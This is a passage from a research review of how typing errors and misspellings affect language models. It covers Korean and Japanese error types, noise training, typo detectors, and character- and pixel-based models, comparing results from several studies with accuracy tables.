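Human misspellings therefore seem to have hurt ranking much less than swaps did. Intact numbers are not enough to explain the difference. The misspelling list contains no numerals, so it left every quantity unchanged, while the swaps could change "12" into "21" and with it the correct answer. But ranking under swaps was no better in the 46% of problems where every number stayed the same.

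There are two reasons to treat the result with caution. First, the 95% confidence interval for swaps runs from 0.517 to 0.633, which just reaches the score for human misspellings. Second, LLaDA solved 76.5% of the problems with human misspellings but only 56.0% of the clean ones in the paper's main experiment. Misspellings can't have made the problems that much easier, so the two runs probably differed in some other way, which could have affected the ranking scores too.

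### Common errors and damaging errors in Korean and Japanese

The effect of users' typing errors on a model depends on how common each kind of error is and how much harm it does. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, measured both in Korean. Korean writing groups its letters, called jamo, into syllable blocks. A typing error can turn a block into another valid one, as when dropping the last letter of "gam" leaves "ga", or it can break the block and leave loose letters in the text.

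Lee and Lee added five kinds of error to 35,030 exam questions at five rates from 5% to 25%. They checked these kinds against a Korean collection of about 730,000 real input errors. The table shows each kind's share of the real keyboard errors, some of which count as more than one kind. The last column shows the accuracy of EXAONE-7.8B, a Korean and English model, averaged over the five rates. The model scored 47.2% on clean questions.

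| Error | Share of real keyboard errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing space | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| Wrong key | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| Missing final letter of a syllable | 19.6% | 43.3% |
| Repeated letter | 12.9% | 45.3% |
| Swapped letters | 3.9% | 41.4% |

Because the most common error hardly lowered accuracy and the most damaging one was rare, an average that weights all five error types equally would overstate the harm from ordinary typing. Real typing errors would still reduce the model's accuracy somewhat, since wrong keys and missing letters are both common and harmful. Two much larger systems, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, also lost more accuracy from errors inside syllables than from missing spaces.

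In Japanese, people often type the sound of a word in Latin letters, and software converts it into Japanese characters. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) tested 11 models on errors from this process. Choosing a wrong word that sounds the same, such as "oxidation" for "participation" (both "sanka"), had a limited effect. Swapped and replaced letters consistently lowered accuracy. A single swap before conversion, such as "sanak" for "sanka", can turn the word into nonsense.

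This is consistent with the idea that familiar errors do less harm, because wrong conversions are common in Japanese and each wrong word is a normal word. But the more harmful errors also destroy more of the text. Researchers would have to compare errors that destroy the same amount of text before they could attribute the difference to pretraining.

### What extra noise training adds

Zhao and colleagues' experiments included a small-scale analogue of noise training that left the model unchanged. Their prompts contained up to five worked examples with typos at the same rate as the test question but with correct answers, so a model could see how to answer misspelled questions. More examples improved overall performance, up to three in the Gemma and Qwen families, but the gap between clean and noisy text hardly changed. Results from at most five examples provide little evidence about training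 on thousands.

Yadav and colleagues trained the model to give the same output for problems with swapped letters as the original model gave for the clean versions. They used only 200 problems and updated a small set of added weights. Their approach resembles Namysl and colleagues' second training method, in which the model learned to keep its output stable under noise.

They report that the method recovers most of the lost accuracy, but the result depends on the test set. On 100 problems with swaps, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.0%. On the larger set of 400, it rose only from 37.2% to 40.5%. The original model solved 56.0% of the clean problems, so the method recovered about 18% of the lost accuracy on the larger set. Both training and testing used swaps, so neither result measures transfer to other kinds of noise.

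A third experiment varied the share of altered instructions in the data used for instruction tuning. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave these results on school mathematics problems:

| Instructions used for tuning | Clean test | Fully altered test |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 79.9 | 42.7 |
| Clean | 80.6 | 44.6 |
| All altered | 80.0 | 45.1 |

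Tuning on altered instead of clean instructions raised the score on altered tests by half a point, about 1% of the loss. The standard deviations are around one point, so there may have been no gain. The score also covers all alterations together and doesn't isolate misspellings. In the table, the model tuned on altered instructions scores 2.4 points higher on altered tests than the untuned model, but clean tuning alone accounts for 1.9 of those points, so a clean-tuned control is essential.

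None of these experiments fine-tuned a large language model on one kind of character noise and then measured its accuracy on another kind or on human misspellings, so the evidence on whether noise training transfers still comes mainly from smaller models. A direct test would fine-tune copies of one open model on the same prompts, leaving them clean for one copy, adding random edits for another, and adding misspellings from half of a list for a third. Every copy would then answer questions with other types of edits and with misspellings from the other half of the list. The test would need only modest hardware, since Yadav and colleagues ran all their experiments on two consumer graphics cards.

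### Detecting an unseen error type

Lee and Lee tested on error types that were absent from training, but they trained a detector, not the language model. The detector is a linear classifier that uses a hidden state to estimate whether the question contains typos. They trained it on three of the four kinds of letter-level error and tested it on the fourth, with different questions.

Detecting a kind of error after training only on the other kinds worked well for all four language models, with average scores from 0.905 to 0.943, where 0.5 is chance. Swaps were the easiest to detect and missing final letters the hardest. When only 5% of syllables contained errors, the average was still between 0.79 and 0.85. The models evidently represent different errors in similar ways.

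Lee and Lee found that models detect different kinds of noise by the same sign, a question Zhang and colleagues' work on learnability had left open. Lee and Lee did not train any language model to disregard that sign, so it remains untested whether training a model to disregard it in one kind of noise would help with another.

Yadav and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean problems and problems with swaps to predict from LLaDA's hidden states whether an answer was correct. The benefit transferred to two kinds of noise that were new to the classifier. It raised the ranking score from 0.613 to 0.740 on problems with keyboard typos and from 0.652 to 0.759 on problems with inserted letters. The classifier could help a user decide which answers to trust, but it didn't change the answers.

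Detecting errors doesn't remove their harm. Lee and Lee used their detector to decide when a model should reason step by step. For this purpose they trained it on all four kinds of error, so the results don't measure transfer to unseen kinds. With EXAONE-7.8B, accuracy on questions with swapped letters rose from 41.4% to 44.7%, almost the same as when the model reasoned about every question.

Reasoning also raised accuracy on clean questions, so most of this gain isn't robustness. In three of the four models, wrong-key errors reduced accuracy more with reasoning than without it. Qwen3-4B lost 3.7 points to these errors when it answered directly and 5.8 points when it reasoned about every question. Warning a model that the question might contain typos changed its accuracy on wrong-key errors by at most one point, and lowered it in two of the four models.

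Correcting the questions first was no better. Lee and Lee tried KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector not designed for errors inside syllables. It lowered all four models' accuracy on wrong-key errors. In one badly garbled question, it replaced "accounting information" with just "information". Correctors prepared for the wrong kind of error also introduced new errors in the tests on Zéroe and on Uzbek text.

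### Fragments or wrong letters

A typo changes a word's spelling and usually makes the tokenizer split the word into unfamiliar pieces. Researchers can study the effect of the split alone by keeping the correct spelling and giving the model, for example, "prob" and "able" instead of the single token "probable".

Large models handle unusually split text fairly well. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that when Chinese text was split into single characters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.2% on a knowledge test and from 78.8% to 76.8% in mathematics. A Chinese character carries much more meaning than a Latin letter, so the result may not hold equally for English. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo-2's ability to write correct programs from unusually split prompts grew during pretraining and rose sharply when its developers tuned it to follow instructions.

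If unfamiliar pieces do so little harm by themselves, much of the remaining loss in large models may come from the wrong letters. The tokenizer still makes a difference. Altıntaş and colleagues observed that single-letter errors tend to disrupt tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens more than those that use smaller pieces. With smaller pieces, a wrong letter changes less of the word's tokenization.

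### Models that read characters, bytes or pixels

A model that reads characters avoids the problem of unfamiliar pieces, because one wrong letter changes only one unit of its input. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compares CANINE, a character-level model, with BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which read subword tokens. All four had the same further training in judging sentence similarity. With character noise at a rate of 10%, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the other three kept 49% to 55%. When the noise affected whole words, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE's advantage was limited to character noise.

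CANINE still lost 30% of its score, so reading characters gives only partial tolerance of misspellings. Reading bytes probably does too, since ByT5, the byte-level model behind the Uzbek corrector, did worse on scanned text after training on random noise.

Pixel-based models read text as an image, so no tokenizer splits the words, and "doctor" and "doctro" look much alike in a typical font. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares one such model, PIXEL-base, with BERT. Both were pretrained on similar English sources, mainly Wikipedia and books, so differing exposure to misspellings is unlikely to explain a large difference between them.

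Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,000 clean examples per task and added MulTypo's typos only to the test data. The table shows the percentage accuracy on judging film reviews and on inference.

| Model | Reviews, clean | 20% typos | 40% typos | Inference, clean | 20% typos | 40% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.3 | 84.2 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| RoBERTa | 93.9 | 89.0 | 86.1 | 83.2 | 72.8 | 67.2 |
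| PIXEL-base | 85.5 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 57.8 |

Typos reduced PIXEL-base's accuracy far less than BERT's. At the highest typo rate, PIXEL-base's accuracy on reviews was 3 points lower than on clean text, while BERT's was nearly 19 points lower. The typos split words into more tokens, which made BERT's input almost 30% longer, but the number of image patches that PIXEL-base read stayed nearly the same. Neither model had noise training, so the experiment shows that reading text as pixels can make a model more tolerant of typos without training on any type of edit.

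That tolerance rarely made PIXEL-base the better choice. It overtook BERT only on film reviews with typos in 40% of words, and RoBERTa was more accurate than either at every noise rate. RoBERTa reads subword tokens like BERT, but its developers trained it on far more text, including web pages. Its accuracy fell less than half as much as BERT's on reviews, though only slightly less on inference. A small drop means little if the model starts from a low score. For example, a tiny pixel model lost half a point on inference, but its clean accuracy was 36.4%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing.

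Pixel-based models are also harder to fine-tune. Tang and colleagues trained BERT and PIXEL-base on an inference task ten times at each of six learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step. BERT learned the task in all 60 runs. PIXEL-base learned it in at most nine of the ten runs at each middle rate and in none at the lowest or highest.

MulTypo's typos also suit a model that reads text as images, because most of them change one letter and leave the rest of the word looking the same. A phonetic misspelling such as "nacherly" for "naturally" changes much more of the word's image. Tang and colleagues didn't test human misspellings, so their results don't show whether reading pixels helps with the errors people make when they don't know how to spell a word.
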